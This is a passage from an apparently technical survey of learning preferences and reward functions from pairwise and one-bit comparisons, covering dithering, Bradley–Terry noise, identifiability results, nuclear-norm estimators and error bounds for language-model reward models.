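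The experiment is weaker evidence about one-bit data in general. About 55 per cent of the ratings in this dataset are 4 or 5, so always predicting yes would have been nearly as accurate as the standard method. The test also scored yes-or-no predictions, which favours the one-bit method because it is fitted to yes-or-no data. Because nobody knows the viewers' true utilities, the experiment tested prediction, not recovery of the table.

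### Noise that the questioner adds

Engineers often add noise deliberately before reducing a measurement to one bit, a technique called *dithering*. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) base their method in *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization* on the fact that if x lies between −γ and γ, and Λ is uniformly random over the same range, then the average of γ × sign(x + Λ) is exactly x.

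For x = 1 and γ = 4, the sum x + Λ is positive when Λ is above −1, which has probability 5/8. The average is therefore 4 × (5/8 − 3/8) = 1. Each scaled sign is 4 or −4, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so a learner has to combine many of them. A narrower range for Λ would make the scaled signs less variable, but it must still cover x. If x were 6, every sign would be positive and the average would be 4 instead of 6.

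The method replaces each missing number with its scaled sign, then fits a low-rank table by least squares with a nuclear-norm penalty. If the original noise is well behaved, the mean squared error for a d × d table of rank r is at most of order rd log d log n/n, which is close to the best possible rate even with the full measurements. The learner doesn't need to know the distribution of the original noise, because the argument uses only the dither's distribution. If the original noise sometimes takes extreme values, the method first cuts off large measurements, and the error shrinks more slowly.

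In *Matrix Completion from One-Bit Dither Samples*, Eamaz, Yeganegi and Soltanalian (2023) also use the values of the dithers. They compare each sampled entry with several random thresholds, so each answer places the entry above or below a known number. The algorithm searches for a table with a small nuclear norm that satisfies all the inequalities. With 100 thresholds spread randomly between −4 and 4, the interval that contains an entry of 1 is about 0.16 wide on average. Averaging 100 scaled signs and ignoring the thresholds would give a standard error of about 0.39. This advantage depends on consistent answers, since one mistake can exclude the true value. Eamaz and colleagues therefore relax the inequalities when the entries are noisy.

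Eamaz and colleagues object to Davenport and colleagues' reliance on natural noise, because nobody controls it and it may not have the distribution that the theorem needs. But to use a dither, the questioner must be able to shift the quantity by a known amount before the answer comes back. A small circuit can do this in an electronic sensor, but it is harder to do with people. Eamaz and colleagues give the example of a viewer who judges an anime series by comparing it with a favourite show. The viewer's utility for the favourite is unknown, so the learner doesn't know the threshold.

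A learner could add a price difference to a comparison, for example by asking whether a viewer would still choose film P if it cost £2 more than film Q. Varying the difference would show how strong the preference is in pounds. To convert pounds into utility, the learner would also need to know how much each viewer values money.

### Deterministic comparisons

The same problem arises with pairwise comparisons, where each answer depends on a utility gap instead of a single entry. If a viewer values films P, Q and R at 2, 1 and 0, deterministic answers reveal only the order P, Q, R, and they would be the same if the utilities were 100, 1 and 0.99. Expected outcomes distinguish the two cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the viewer picks Q over R with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.50 in the second.

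The theorems of Ge and colleagues show that learning from comparisons depends heavily on the learner's goal and on who chooses the questions. In their model, utility is a weighted sum of m known features, each between 0 and 1. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, which fixes the scale that deterministic answers could not reveal.

To predict which option in a new pair has the higher utility, the learner needs on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε deterministic answers, where ε is the tolerated share of wrong predictions and δ is the probability of failure. Each answer shows which side of a plane the difference between the two options lies on, so the result follows from classical theory about learning such planes.

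Estimating the weights from the same kind of data can be impossible. Suppose every question compares a laptop with one that is both faster and lighter. Everyone picks the better machine, whatever weight they give to speed, so a learner could predict every answer perfectly and still know nothing about the weights. Ge and colleagues write in their introduction that polynomially many answers are not enough, but their proof shows that no finite number is enough for this distribution of questions.

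Random answers to the same questions do carry information. Suppose the better laptop leads by 0.8 in speed and 0.2 in lightness, and let w be the weight on speed. The utility gap is then 0.2 + 0.6w. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a buyer with w = 0.25 picks the better laptop with probability 0.587, and a buyer with w = 0.75 with probability 0.657. Knowing the exact probability for this one comparison would therefore determine w. About 800 random answers would usually distinguish the two buyers. Deterministic answers never would, because both buyers would always pick the better laptop. Ge and colleagues write that a structured model such as Bradley–Terry "actually provides more information to each query".

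Noise still makes some tasks harder. If two options differ in utility by only 0.01, one deterministic answer shows which is better. A random answer favors the better option with probability 0.5025, so a learner would need about 160,000 of them to be reasonably sure. Ge and colleagues use such near-ties to prove that learning to predict the better option from random answers is not efficient for the worst distributions of questions. If the questions are well spread out, near-ties are rare and efficient prediction is possible.

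Learners who choose their own questions can also recover the weights from deterministic answers. Suppose two features have weights w and 1 − w, and one option leads by 1 − t in the first feature and trails by t in the second. Its advantage in utility is w(1 − t) − (1 − w)t = w − t, so the answer shows whether w is above t. Six questions, each halving the remaining range, locate w within an interval of width 0.02. For m features, the number of questions needed is of order m log(√m/ε), where ε is now the error in the weights. The second feature here acts as a dither, since it lets the questioner set a known threshold.

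When answers are random, the learner can repeat each question and take the majority answer, but questions close to the threshold are nearly ties. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the number of repetitions grows in proportion to 1/ε², whereas the number of questions needed with deterministic answers grows only with log(1/ε).

Research on utility elicitation often assumes that people answer consistently. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), for example, assumes that the person has one true utility function and answers without error. Each answer then rules out some of the remaining utility functions, and the main difficulty is designing questions that rule out as many as possible.

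*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests one method with deterministic and random simulated answers. For deterministic answers, the method looks for weights that satisfy every comparison. Several sets of weights may do so, and the method next asks about a pair on which they disagree. In one traffic-control task, 1,000 deterministic answers and 2,000 random ones each led to an average score of 0.90 out of 1. The score measures only how well the learned function ranks sequences of events, not whether it recovers the strength of the preferences.

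### Rewards for sequences of actions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trying to collect a numerical reward at each step. The *return* of a sequence of steps is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked which reward functions a learner could not rule out even with unlimited data of a given kind.

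In their model of random comparisons, which they call Boltzmann noise, the probability of preferring one sequence to another is the logistic function of a known constant times the difference in return. This is the Bradley–Terry model with returns as utilities. If people compare sequences of any length, the choice probabilities determine the reward of every step that can occur. They also determine the additive constant that usually remains unknown, because the comparisons include an empty sequence, whose return is zero. If people compare only complete sequences from the start, the choice probabilities do not reveal a constant added to every return, or some shifts of reward between earlier and later steps that preserve the differences in return.

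Multiplying every reward by a positive number never changes the answer to a deterministic comparison. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments this scale is the only further ambiguity, because comparing sums of rewards reveals their ratios. In others, any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero gives the same answers.

The missing strengths can change which action is best. Suppose a robot can either get a middling result for certain or toss a coin for the best result, worth 3, or the worst, worth 0. The toss is worth 1.5 on average, so the robot should toss the coin if the middling result is worth 1, but not if it is worth 2. Deterministic comparisons of the three results are the same in both cases. Skalse and colleagues find that such data are not enough for choosing the best actions when outcomes are uncertain, while most other kinds of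 data are enough despite the ambiguity they leave.

Comparisons between gambles would supply the missing information. Suppose the questioner offers a choice between the middling result for certain and a gamble that gives the best result with probability p and the worst otherwise. Someone who maximises expected return switches to the gamble at p = 1/3 if the middling result is worth 1, and at p = 2/3 if it is worth 2. Here p is again a threshold the questioner controls. With enough such questions, deterministic answers fix every return up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

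### How much depends on the assumed noise

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their positive results on recovering strengths from randomness "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise", and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal strengths at all. If people pick the worse option 10 per cent of the time, however large the utility gap, every choice probability is 0.9 or 0.1, and the answers reveal only the order. In the theorem of Davenport and colleagues, such a link would have zero slope away from the origin and an infinite β.

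Less extreme changes also matter. The logistic link converts probabilities of 0.731 and 0.953 into gaps of 1 and 3. The standard normal link converts them into 0.62 and 1.67, so the larger gap is 2.7 times the smaller one instead of 3 times. On this view, the ratio comes partly from an assumption about errors, so the learner has not measured how much stronger one preference is than another.

In principle, a learner can use the data to check which link is right, because utility gaps must add up. If P beats Q and Q beats R with probability 0.731 each, then P beats R with probability 0.881 under the logistic link and 0.891 under the normal link. But even a learner that knew the first two probabilities exactly would need about 16,000 answers about P and R to tell the two links apart reliably.

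A stronger reply doesn't require knowing the exact link. If the same increasing link applies to every pair, equal choice probabilities mean equal utility gaps. When P beats Q exactly as often as Q beats R, Q's utility is halfway between those of P and R. With enough options, a learner could find a chain of equal steps and measure larger gaps by counting them, which deterministic answers don't allow. But this argument fails if people find some pairs easier to compare than others, because equal probabilities could then come from unequal gaps.

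A questioner who can use dithering avoids the problem, because the added randomness has a known distribution. Someone who only wants to predict choices needs the probabilities, not the gaps, so a moderately wrong link may do little harm. The objection is strongest when a learner interprets the recovered numbers as strengths of preference, and people's choices may not follow any single link.

### Repeated answers and consistent people

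Averaging more and more independent answers to the same question removes the randomness from a comparison. So does finding people whose answers vary less, but the two methods produce different data. The table shows both for utility gaps of 1 and 3 under the logistic link.

| Data | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One random answer | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |
| Average of 100 answers | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
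| Average of 10,000 answers | 0.731 ± 0.004 | 0.953 ± 0.002 |
| Unlimited answers (the expected outcome) | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| Choice probability with half as much noise | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| Choice probability with a tenth as much noise | 0.99995 | 1.00000 |
| Choice probability with no noise (deterministic) | 1 | 1 |

Averaging answers makes the difference between the two utility gaps clearer, but that difference disappears from the answers as people become more consistent. Utility gaps are hard to recover from expected outcomes when people are very consistent or the gaps are large.

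Expected outcomes are still the most informative of the three kinds of data for any given set of questions. A learner who has them can produce the other two. Rounding each probability to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives the deterministic answers (apart from ties), and tossing a coin weighted by that probability gives a random answer. The reverse conversion is impossible, since neither a deterministic answer nor a single random answer determines the choice probability. Skalse and colleagues prove the general principle behind the rounding step, which is that anything computed from a data source leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward function as the source itself.

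Deterministic answers are much better for ranking two nearly tied options, but random answers are better for learning strengths when the questioner can't set thresholds.

A theorem about expected outcomes therefore does not become approximately true as annotators become more careful. If they never contradicted themselves, their answers would be deterministic, and treating those answers as expected outcomes under the logistic link would imply an infinite utility gap for every preference, however slight.

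## What has been proved for random binary comparisons

Researchers proved recovery theorems for random binary comparisons about ten years before Sankagiri and colleagues published their theorem for noiseless comparisons. Most of these earlier theorems concern estimators that search over the whole utility matrix at once, and because that search is convex, it needs no warm start. The theorems answer much of the question of how many random answers a learner needs for a given accuracy, but they do not provide a fast algorithm for large tables.

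### Penalised likelihood over the whole table

Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, gave the first such guarantee. Their learner receives m random answers about randomly chosen people and pairs, then finds the utility matrix X that minimises

(average of ln(1 + e^z) − wz over the answers) + λ‖X‖_*/√(n₁n₂).

Here z is the utility gap that X implies for a question, and w is the recorded answer, 1 or 0. The first term is the same likelihood loss as before, and the second is the nuclear norm penalty from matrix completion. Every row of X must sum to zero, and no entry may exceed α.

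Suppose the true table has rank r, a root-mean-square utility of at most 1 and no entry larger than α. If λ is large enough, then with high probability

root-mean-square error per entry ≤ C max(α, 1/ξ) √(r(n₁ + n₂) log(n₁ + n₂)/m).

The constant ξ is the slope of the logistic curve at 2α, the largest possible gap between two utilities. Doubling the number of answers halves the bound on the squared error. The earlier sketch for gradient descent gave the same rate without the logarithm, but its error bound, unlike this one, also grew with κ, the ratio between the strongest and weakest patterns in the table.

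The proof starts from the fact that the estimate minimises the loss plus penalty, so the true table cannot do better. If Δ is the error divided by √(n₁n₂), this implies that

(ξ/6)‖Δ‖_F² ≤ 2λ‖Δ‖_*.

The left side comes from a curvature bound of the kind Negahban and Wainwright proved for matrix completion, which Lu and Negahban adapt to comparisons. The right side comes from the penalty and the sampling noise, and the noise again determines how large λ must be. The penalty also keeps the error close to low rank, so ‖Δ‖_* is at most a constant times √r ‖Δ‖_F. Dividing both sides by ‖Δ‖_F gives a bound proportional to λ√r/ξ. The argument holds however the algorithm finds the minimum.

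Lu and Negahban also show that the number of comparisons a learner needs is of the same order as the number of ratings it would need, even though ten ratings by one person imply 45 pairwise comparisons. In their simulations on square tables of rank 4 with 100 to 250 people, the squared error fell at the predicted rate.

The theorem's constants are too large for tables of that size. It requires λ to be at least 32√(N log N/m), where N is the average of n₁ and n₂, and it covers only samples smaller than N² log N. For 200 people and 300 options, the limit is about 345,000 answers, so λ must be above 2. The estimate is nonzero only if the gradient of the loss at zero has a singular value larger than λ. At the largest permitted sample, no singular value would exceed about 1, so the estimator would return a table of zeros.

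### Guarantees for the probabilities

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, independently analysed a similar estimator. They minimise the loss subject to a limit on the nuclear norm, which they can set to α√(r n₁n₂) if the table has rank r and no entry larger than α. Their theorem covers any loss whose slope is at most 1. For the likelihood loss, it bounds the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true and estimated choice probabilities. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, this divergence is

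p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when q = p and always at least 2(p − q)². For example, estimating a probability of 0.73 as 0.60 gives a divergence of about 0.037.

If no person–option combination is much more common than the others, the expected average divergence is at most a constant times

α√(r(n₁ + n₂)/m) log(n₁ + n₂).

The bound grows only in proportion to α and does not contain the slope ξ. Davenport and colleagues' bound for probabilities in one-bit matrix completion has the same advantage. Park and colleagues build on its proof.

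A lower bound, which matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, shows that no algorithm can do much better on every table within the nuclear norm limit. For 2,000 people, 3,000 options and rank 3, it implies at least about 7.5 answers per person, before constants. The upper bound is larger by a factor of (ln 5,000)², or about 73, which gives about 540 answers per person.

Halving this bound takes four times as many answers, while halving Lu and Negahban's bound on the squared error takes twice as many. As in one-bit matrix completion, the first bound shrinks more slowly because it also covers tables that are only approximately low rank.

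### Which pairs people compare

Negahban and colleagues extended the penalised likelihood to data in which some pairs are more common than others. They describe the sampling by a graph whose nodes are the options. The weight P_jk of a line between two options is proportional to how often people compare them. The *Laplacian* of this graph is the matrix L = D − P, where the diagonal matrix D contains the row sums of P. The penalty becomes the nuclear norm of XL^(1/2), and the theorem bounds

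(1/n₁)‖(X̂ − X)L^(1/2)‖_F².

This is half the average squared error in the utility gap for a new question drawn the same way as the data. The accuracy guarantee therefore covers the kinds of questions in the data. Estimating every gap accurately also requires a well-connected graph.

The simulations illustrate the difference with 300 people and 300 options. In one design, people could compare any two options. In another, the options formed two groups, and people could compare only one pair across them. When utilities were similar in both groups, the designs performed about equally well. When one group had higher utilities on average, only the linking pair gave information about the difference between the groups, and the error over the whole table was much larger. The error on questions like those in the data hardly changed.

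Comparisons within one group of items can improve estimates for another group, even if nobody compares items across the two. If people compare cars only with cars and phones only with phones, their choices among cars still reveal features of their taste that matter for phones. For G equally large groups, the theory predicts that fitting them separately multiplies the error by about √G compared with fitting them together. In the simulations, the error from joint fitting stayed roughly constant as G increased, while the error from separate fitting grew, but more slowly than predicted.

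The same paper compares ways of asking people for preferences. A full ranking of k options reduces the required number of rankings by about a factor of k. If a person instead makes a single choice from a menu, the error bound does not improve as the menu gets longer, because the person still supplies only one answer. A click on one of four titles is therefore not equivalent to three independent comparisons.

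Negahban and colleagues also tested their estimator for rankings on the ratings of 7,200 people who had each rated 100 jokes. They turned the ratings into rankings, fitted several models to each person's ranking of some of the jokes, and used the models to predict that person's ranking of the rest. With very little training data, a single ranking shared by everyone predicted best. With more data, the low-rank model predicted better than both the shared ranking and a model without the nuclear norm penalty. Like the experiment on MovieLens ratings, this one tested prediction rather than recovery.

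### How much the range of utilities matters

When people can compare any pair equally often, the upper bound of Negahban and colleagues on the root-mean-square error is, apart from a smaller term,

C(α + 1/ξ) √(r max(n₁, n₂) log(n₁ + n₂)/m).

For large samples, their lower bound is of order e^(−α)√(rn₁/m). If the numbers of people and options are similar and α stays fixed, the bounds differ by a logarithmic factor and a constant factor. The constant can be very large. When α = 5, as in most of their simulations, 1/ξ is about 22,000 and e^(−α) is about 0.007, so the ratio of these two factors alone is more than 3 million.

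Lu and Negahban consider the dependence on ξ natural, because telling two very large gaps apart is like measuring the bias of a coin that almost always lands heads. Negahban and colleagues, however, think the exponential growth is probably a weakness of the analysis. In their simulations with 50 people and 50 options, the error grew at most linearly with α.

A simple calculation suggests that both are partly right. Suppose a learner knows how the options are spaced between −5 and 5, but not how strong one person's preferences are. The true gap between the best and worst options is 10, and the learner wants to estimate it with a standard error of 1.

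If the options are spread evenly over the range, about 450 random answers are enough, because many questions involve small but nonzero gaps, whose choice probabilities indicate the scale of the larger ones. If half the options are at −5 and the other half at 5, the learner needs about 44,000 answers, because half the questions are ties, which give no information about strength, and the rest almost always produce the expected answer.

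The second table shows that no estimator can avoid exponential dependence on the range in every case. But the bounds apply the smallest possible slope to every question, so they are far too loose when utilities are well spread out. If the gaps were evenly distributed between −10 and 10, the average slope would be 0.05, about 1,100 times the slope at 10. Random tables like those in the simulations have many moderate gaps, which explains why the simulated errors grew so slowly.

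### Why these estimators are slow

The standard algorithm for the penalised likelihood alternates between taking a gradient step on the whole utility table and soft-thresholding the table's singular values. Both operations work with n₁n₂ numbers, although only about r(n₁ + n₂) are needed to describe the answer.

For a million people and 100,000 films, the table has 100 billion entries, which take 800 gigabytes to store at the usual eight bytes each. The algorithm also needs a singular value decomposition at every step. With ten features, the thin matrices would occupy 88 megabytes.

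For this reason, Park and colleagues offer a second algorithm, AltSVM, which works with the thin matrices. It holds the options' features fixed while it updates the people's features, then does the reverse. Each half is a convex problem, and the updates for different people can run in parallel. The loss they recommend is max(0, 1 − s)², where s is the estimated gap in favour of the option the person picked, so it penalises any gap below 1. AltSVM ranked options better than common alternatives on many datasets, but the overall problem is nonconvex, and Park and colleagues do not prove that AltSVM finds the best fit.

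Negahban and colleagues describe three stages of research on matrix completion: analysis of the convex program, then of a faster method that computes a starting guess and improves it by descent, and finally of descent from any starting point. They place their own work on comparisons in the first stage and name two open problems for the second: finding a good starting guess and analysing gradient descent on the nonconvex likelihood.

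The noiseless theorem of Sankagiri and colleagues is a partial answer to the second problem, which Negahban and colleagues posed for random choices.

### Exact and one-bit answers in one model

Canal and colleagues study both noiseless and random answers in one paper. The learner knows d features of every option, and each person prefers options near an unknown ideal point. The learner must find both the ideal points and a matrix M, shared by everyone, that describes how distance depends on the features. When people choose colours, M might give lightness more weight than redness.

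The model contains the product Mu_k, where u_k is person k's ideal point, and this product would normally make the problem nonconvex. Because the options' features are known, the learner can treat v_k = −2Mu_k as the unknown, which makes the difference in squared distance linear in M and v_k. This substitution doesn't work for a low-rank utility table, where the features of both people and options are unknown.

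The matrix M contains d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, and each of K people adds d more. In the noiseless half of the paper, each exact answer is one linear equation. At least

d(d + 1)/2 + dK

answers are necessary, and Canal and colleagues construct sets of questions for which this number is sufficient. With ten features and 100 people, that makes 1,055 answers, or just over ten per person. Someone answering alone would need 65. For questions chosen at random, they prove that a constant multiple of the minimum is enough for one person and conjecture a similar result for many people.

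In the second half, each answer is a single bit. The required sample is still of order d² + dK, apart from logarithms, but it now gives only limited accuracy. The first theorem bounds the *excess risk*, which is how much worse the fitted model predicts new answers than the best model of the same kind. In the example with 100 people, the leading term of this bound is about √(1.3 million/m) for m answers, under natural choices of the scale. Always predicting one half gives an excess risk of at most 0.69, so the bound isn't useful below about 2.8 million answers, or 28,000 per person.

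A separate theorem covers recovery of M and the v_k when the link function is known. It bounds their squared error by a quantity of order

(1/ξ²) √((d² + dK) log d/m),

multiplied by a factor that depends on the options. Here ξ is the smallest slope of the link over the permitted differences in distance. Halving the typical error would take 16 times as many answers under this bound, compared with four times in classical large-sample theory. Canal and colleagues leave the size of the options' factor to future work, so the theorem proves that enough one-bit answers identify the parameters without giving a practical number.

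The proof for noisy comparisons builds on the noiseless analysis. It first shows that the estimated distance differences are close to the true ones, then uses the noiseless result that those differences determine the parameters. The count of unknowns and the convex formulation also carry over, but exact recovery does not.

Canal and colleagues tested the model on answers from 48 people, each of whom had compared every pair of 37 colours in both orders. This is a small exception to Sankagiri's remark that no dataset of users' own comparisons exists. A learned M predicted choices much better than ordinary distance in a standard colour space, and lightness had the most influence on preferences. Sharing M across people helped slightly when each person had answered fewer than 20 questions. With more answers, learning a separate M for each person worked better.

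Adding more people cannot always replace asking each person more questions. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, show that if each person gives at most d exact answers about options in general position, the data reveal nothing about M, even with infinitely many people, because each person's unknown ideal point can explain all of their answers. With ten features, ten exact answers from each of a million people would be compatible with every possible M, but eleven exact answers each from 55 people would be enough to determine M if the questions were suitable.

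This impossibility result also applies to random answers, because their probabilities depend only on the exact differences. Negative results for noiseless data therefore also hold for noisy data, but positive results need a new proof.

Wang and colleagues also show that the learner can overcome this obstacle if the options fall into groups that each vary in only a few directions. Each person can answer a few questions about one group. Many people's answers together determine the distances within each group, and the learner can combine these distances to recover M.

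### Estimating the probabilities first

Fan and colleagues return to the setting where features are unknown, but estimate choice probabilities before utilities. Their three-step estimator uses a table with a row for each person and a column for each *pair* of options.

1. It fits a table of probabilities to the observed answers by least squares, with a nuclear norm penalty.
2. It applies the inverse of the link function to every fitted probability, which gives an estimated utility gap for every person and pair.
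3. For each option, it averages the person's estimated gaps between that option and all the others, which gives the option's centred utility.

The first step combines many answers, so the fitted probabilities, unlike single answers, can be close enough to the truth to invert. The theory assumes that utilities are bounded, which keeps the true probabilities away from 0 and 1. It also assumes that preferences change smoothly with the options' features, so that a table of some moderate rank R approximates the probabilities well.

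The guarantee is simplest when there are about as many people as pairs of options. If each person answers q questions, the root-mean-square error in the utilities is at most of order κ√(R/q), where κ now refers to the table of probabilities. The largest error in any entry is at most of order

κ²μR √(log(n₁ + n₂)/q),

where μ measures incoherence. Fan and colleagues describe this bound on every entry as the first such result for people with different preferences. The number of questions per person depends on R, κ, μ and logarithms but not directly on the number of options.

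However, this requires a very large population. Three thousand options form about 4.5 million pairs. The general bound on the squared error is of order

κ²R(n₁ + n₂²/2)/m,

whereas the bounds for penalised likelihood contain n₁ + n₂ in the same position. For 2,000 people and 3,000 options, the first sum is about 900 times as large as the second. The difference arises because the first step does not use the fact that a gap between two films is the difference of two utilities. It learns features for every pair instead of every film. The table itself would have 9 billion cells, so the method is also expensive to compute, and the gradient descent in its proof does not make it faster.

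The main benefit is a way to calculate confidence intervals. The nuclear norm penalty pulls estimates towards simpler tables, which biases them. Fan and colleagues remove most of this bias with one correction. For each observed answer w, they add

(w − g(ẑ))/(p g′(ẑ))

to the estimated gap ẑ, where p is the share of pairs that the person compared. If ẑ is 1 and p is 1, a pick of the favoured option adds 1.4 and a pick of the other subtracts 3.7. These corrections average to zero if the estimate is right and otherwise move it towards the truth.

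Averaging the corrected gaps over everyone gives an approximately normal estimate of the population's mean preference, which yields a confidence interval. An interval for one person is harder to construct because a single correction is very noisy. The method splits the data in two, uses each half to correct the other, and keeps only the strongest patterns in the result. The theory assumes that the number of these patterns is known.

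Their test on real data uses Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. They selected 780 users and 40 videos, and converted the share of each video that a user watched into a score from 0 to 13. They then centred the scores for each user, treated them as true utilities, and simulated each user's answers to about half of the 780 possible pairs of videos.

For the ten videos reported, the 95 per cent intervals for the average user's ranking all contained the true rank and spanned at most seven places. The intervals for one randomly selected user were wider, and one spanned 19 of the 40 places. In the table, one of this user's intervals ran from 34 to 38 and missed the true rank of 33, although Fan and colleagues write that the individual intervals also cover the true ranks. A single miss is not evidence against the method, since at least one interval should fail for about one user in 20.

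The simulated answers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a difference of one score point counting as a utility gap of 1. The experiment therefore tests the statistical method on a realistic table of utilities, but not whether viewers would have chosen between videos in this way.

### Reward models with known features

For language models, the options' features often come from the pretrained model itself, which turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers. The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of these numbers. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that learning the weights from comparisons is then logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. This problem is convex and has no hidden features, so neither a warm start nor a nuclear norm is necessary. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*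 (2023) studies reward learning with each prompt treated as an independent decision.

A short calculation gives an error bound. Suppose there are d features, the learner has m random Bradley–Terry answers, and it considers only weights that keep every reward gap in the data between −B and B. The fitted weights have a loss no higher than the true ones. The loss has curvature of at least ξ, the slope of the logistic curve at B, and the sampling noise contributes at most d/(4m) on average. Together these facts imply that

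expected squared error per reward gap ≤ d/(ξ²m),

averaged over the comparisons in the data. Since 1/ξ is roughly e^B, the bound grows like e^(2B).

One common 7-billion-parameter language model produces 4,096 features. With 100,000 comparisons, the bound is about 1.1 if B is 1 and about 930 if B is 5. The second bound is useless because the squared error cannot exceed 100 when B is 5. Classical large-sample theory reduces the bound to about d/(ξm), which gives 0.2 and 6.2. For predicted probabilities, the same theory gives an average divergence of about d/(2m), or 0.02, regardless of B. A reward model can therefore predict choices well while its largest reward gaps remain uncertain.

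Further training can lead to bad behaviour even when the errors in the data's reward gaps are small, because the comparisons may contain little information about the answers that the trained model will produce. This problem is called poor *coverage*.

Suppose rewards depend on accuracy, with a weight of 1, and length, with a weight of −1, because people dislike long answers. In each comparison, the two answers differ by 1 in accuracy but only by 0.01 in length, and the two differences are unrelated. After 10,000 noisy comparisons, the standard error is about 0.02 for the weight on accuracy and 2.3 for the weight on length. The reward model is still accurate on pairs like those in the data, because an error of 2.3 in the weight on length changes the difference in reward between two answers by only 0.023. But the estimated weight on length is positive about one time in three. Training a language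 model to maximise this reward would then push it towards much longer answers, which people like less.

The expected outcomes of two suitable comparisons would determine both weights exactly, even though the lengths differ so little. If the length never varied, neither expected outcomes nor random answers would determine its weight.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point, which Liu and colleagues describe as protection against an imperfect reward model. This helps because the comparisons usually come from answers similar to those the model produced before training. Developers can also be *pessimistic* and judge each way of answering by the lowest reward still plausible given the data. In the example, very long answers would then get a low score because their reward is so uncertain.

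### Data, estimators and algorithms compared

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For the convex methods, standard algorithms find the best fit in polynomial time, but can still be too slow for large tables.

| Result | Data | Estimator | Error guaranteed | Efficient algorithm proved to reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sankagiri and colleagues | Expected outcomes | Gradient descent on hidden features | Tends to zero on a fixed dataset | Yes, from a warm start |
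| Lu and Negahban | Random binary comparisons | Likelihood with nuclear norm penalty | Squared utility error r(n₁ + n₂)/(ξ²m) | Yes, but slow on large tables |
| Park and colleagues | Random binary comparisons | Likelihood with nuclear norm limit | Divergence between probabilities α√(r(n₁ + n₂)/m) | Yes, but slow; not for the faster AltSVM |
| Negahban and colleagues | Random binary comparisons, some pairs more common | Likelihood with penalty adapted to the pairs | Squared error in typical gaps r max(n₁, n₂)/(ξ²m) | Yes, but slow on large tables |
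| Canal and colleagues, exact answers | Differences in squared distance | Linear equations | Zero, from d(d + 1)/2 + dK suitable answers | Yes |
| Canal and colleagues, one-bit answers | Random binary comparisons, known features | Convex likelihood | Squared parameter error √((d² + dK)/m)/ξ², times a factor for the options | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | Random binary comparisons | Least squares on probabilities, then inversion | Squared utility error κ²R(n₁ + n₂²/2)/m, plus a bound on every entry | Yes, but on a table with a column per pair |
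| Reward model with d known features | Random binary comparisons | Logistic regression | Squared error in the data's reward gaps d/(ξ²m) | Yes |
| General low-rank utilities | Random binary comparisons | Gradient descent on hidden features | Sketch only: squared utility error (κ/ξ)²r(n₁ + n₂)/m | No |

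## Ways to observe something closer to the expected outcome

The most direct way to approach an expected outcome is to ask the same person the same question repeatedly. If the person answers L times and the answers are independent, the share of picks for the first option equals p on average and has variance p(1 − p)/L, where p is the probability of choosing that option. Independence is a strong assumption, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistencies leaned systematically in particular directions.

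In the film example, p is 0.73 and p(1 − p) is about 0.197. A standard error of 0.05 therefore requires about 79 answers (0.197/0.05²), and a standard error of 0.01 requires about 1,970.

### Inverting an average

Converting a probability into a utility gap by inverting the link divides a small error in the probability by the link's slope, which is p(1 − p) under the Bradley–Terry model. In the example, an error of 0.05 in the probability becomes 0.25 in the gap, and 0.01 becomes 0.05. The slope is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, so estimating the gap equally precisely takes many more answers. A standard error of 0.25 in the gap takes about 81 answers when the gap is 1, 350 when it is 3 and 2,400 when it is 5.

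The approximation is inaccurate when there are few answers. If a viewer answers ten times and picks film P seven, eight or nine times, the gap estimated by inversion is 0.85, 1.39 or 2.20. If the viewer picks P all ten times, the estimate is infinite, which happens about 4 per cent of the time when the true gap is 1, 62 per cent when it is 3 and 94 per cent when it is 5.

*Ranking Recovery from Limited Comparisons using Low-Rank Matrix Completion* tests what happens when an algorithm treats such averages as exact. The algorithm uses a table of ratios, 1/y − 1, which are infinite when the share y is 0. The ratios are also biased upward, because 1/y rises more when y is too low than it falls when y is too high by the same amount. If two options are equally good, the true ratio is 1, but with ratios capped at 11.2, the average ratio is 3.3 after two answers and still 1.3 after ten, whichever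 option is in the numerator. Some ratios are also much noisier than others, but least squares gives them all equal weight.

In simulations with 50 items whose strengths differed by up to a factor of 8, the paper's truncated maximum-likelihood version ranked the items more accurately than this noiseless version for every number of repeats and every share of observed pairs tested. Its lead shrank with more repeats, as expected if sampling noise caused it. But it also made fewer ranking errors with exact probabilities when few pairs were available, so part of its advantage is not due to noise.

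The noiseless version has a recovery guarantee only if the probability of observing each pair exceeds a certain bound. For 50 items with this range of strengths, that bound is above 6,000, so the guarantee cannot apply.

### One answer per question

Most datasets for language models contain one answer per question, so the observed share is always 0 or 1 and the implied utility gap is infinite.

Likelihood fitting runs into the same problem more gradually. If the person picks the first option, the loss for a candidate gap z is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. With a step size of 1, gradient descent on this single answer brings the gap to about 7 after 1,000 steps and 14 after a million.

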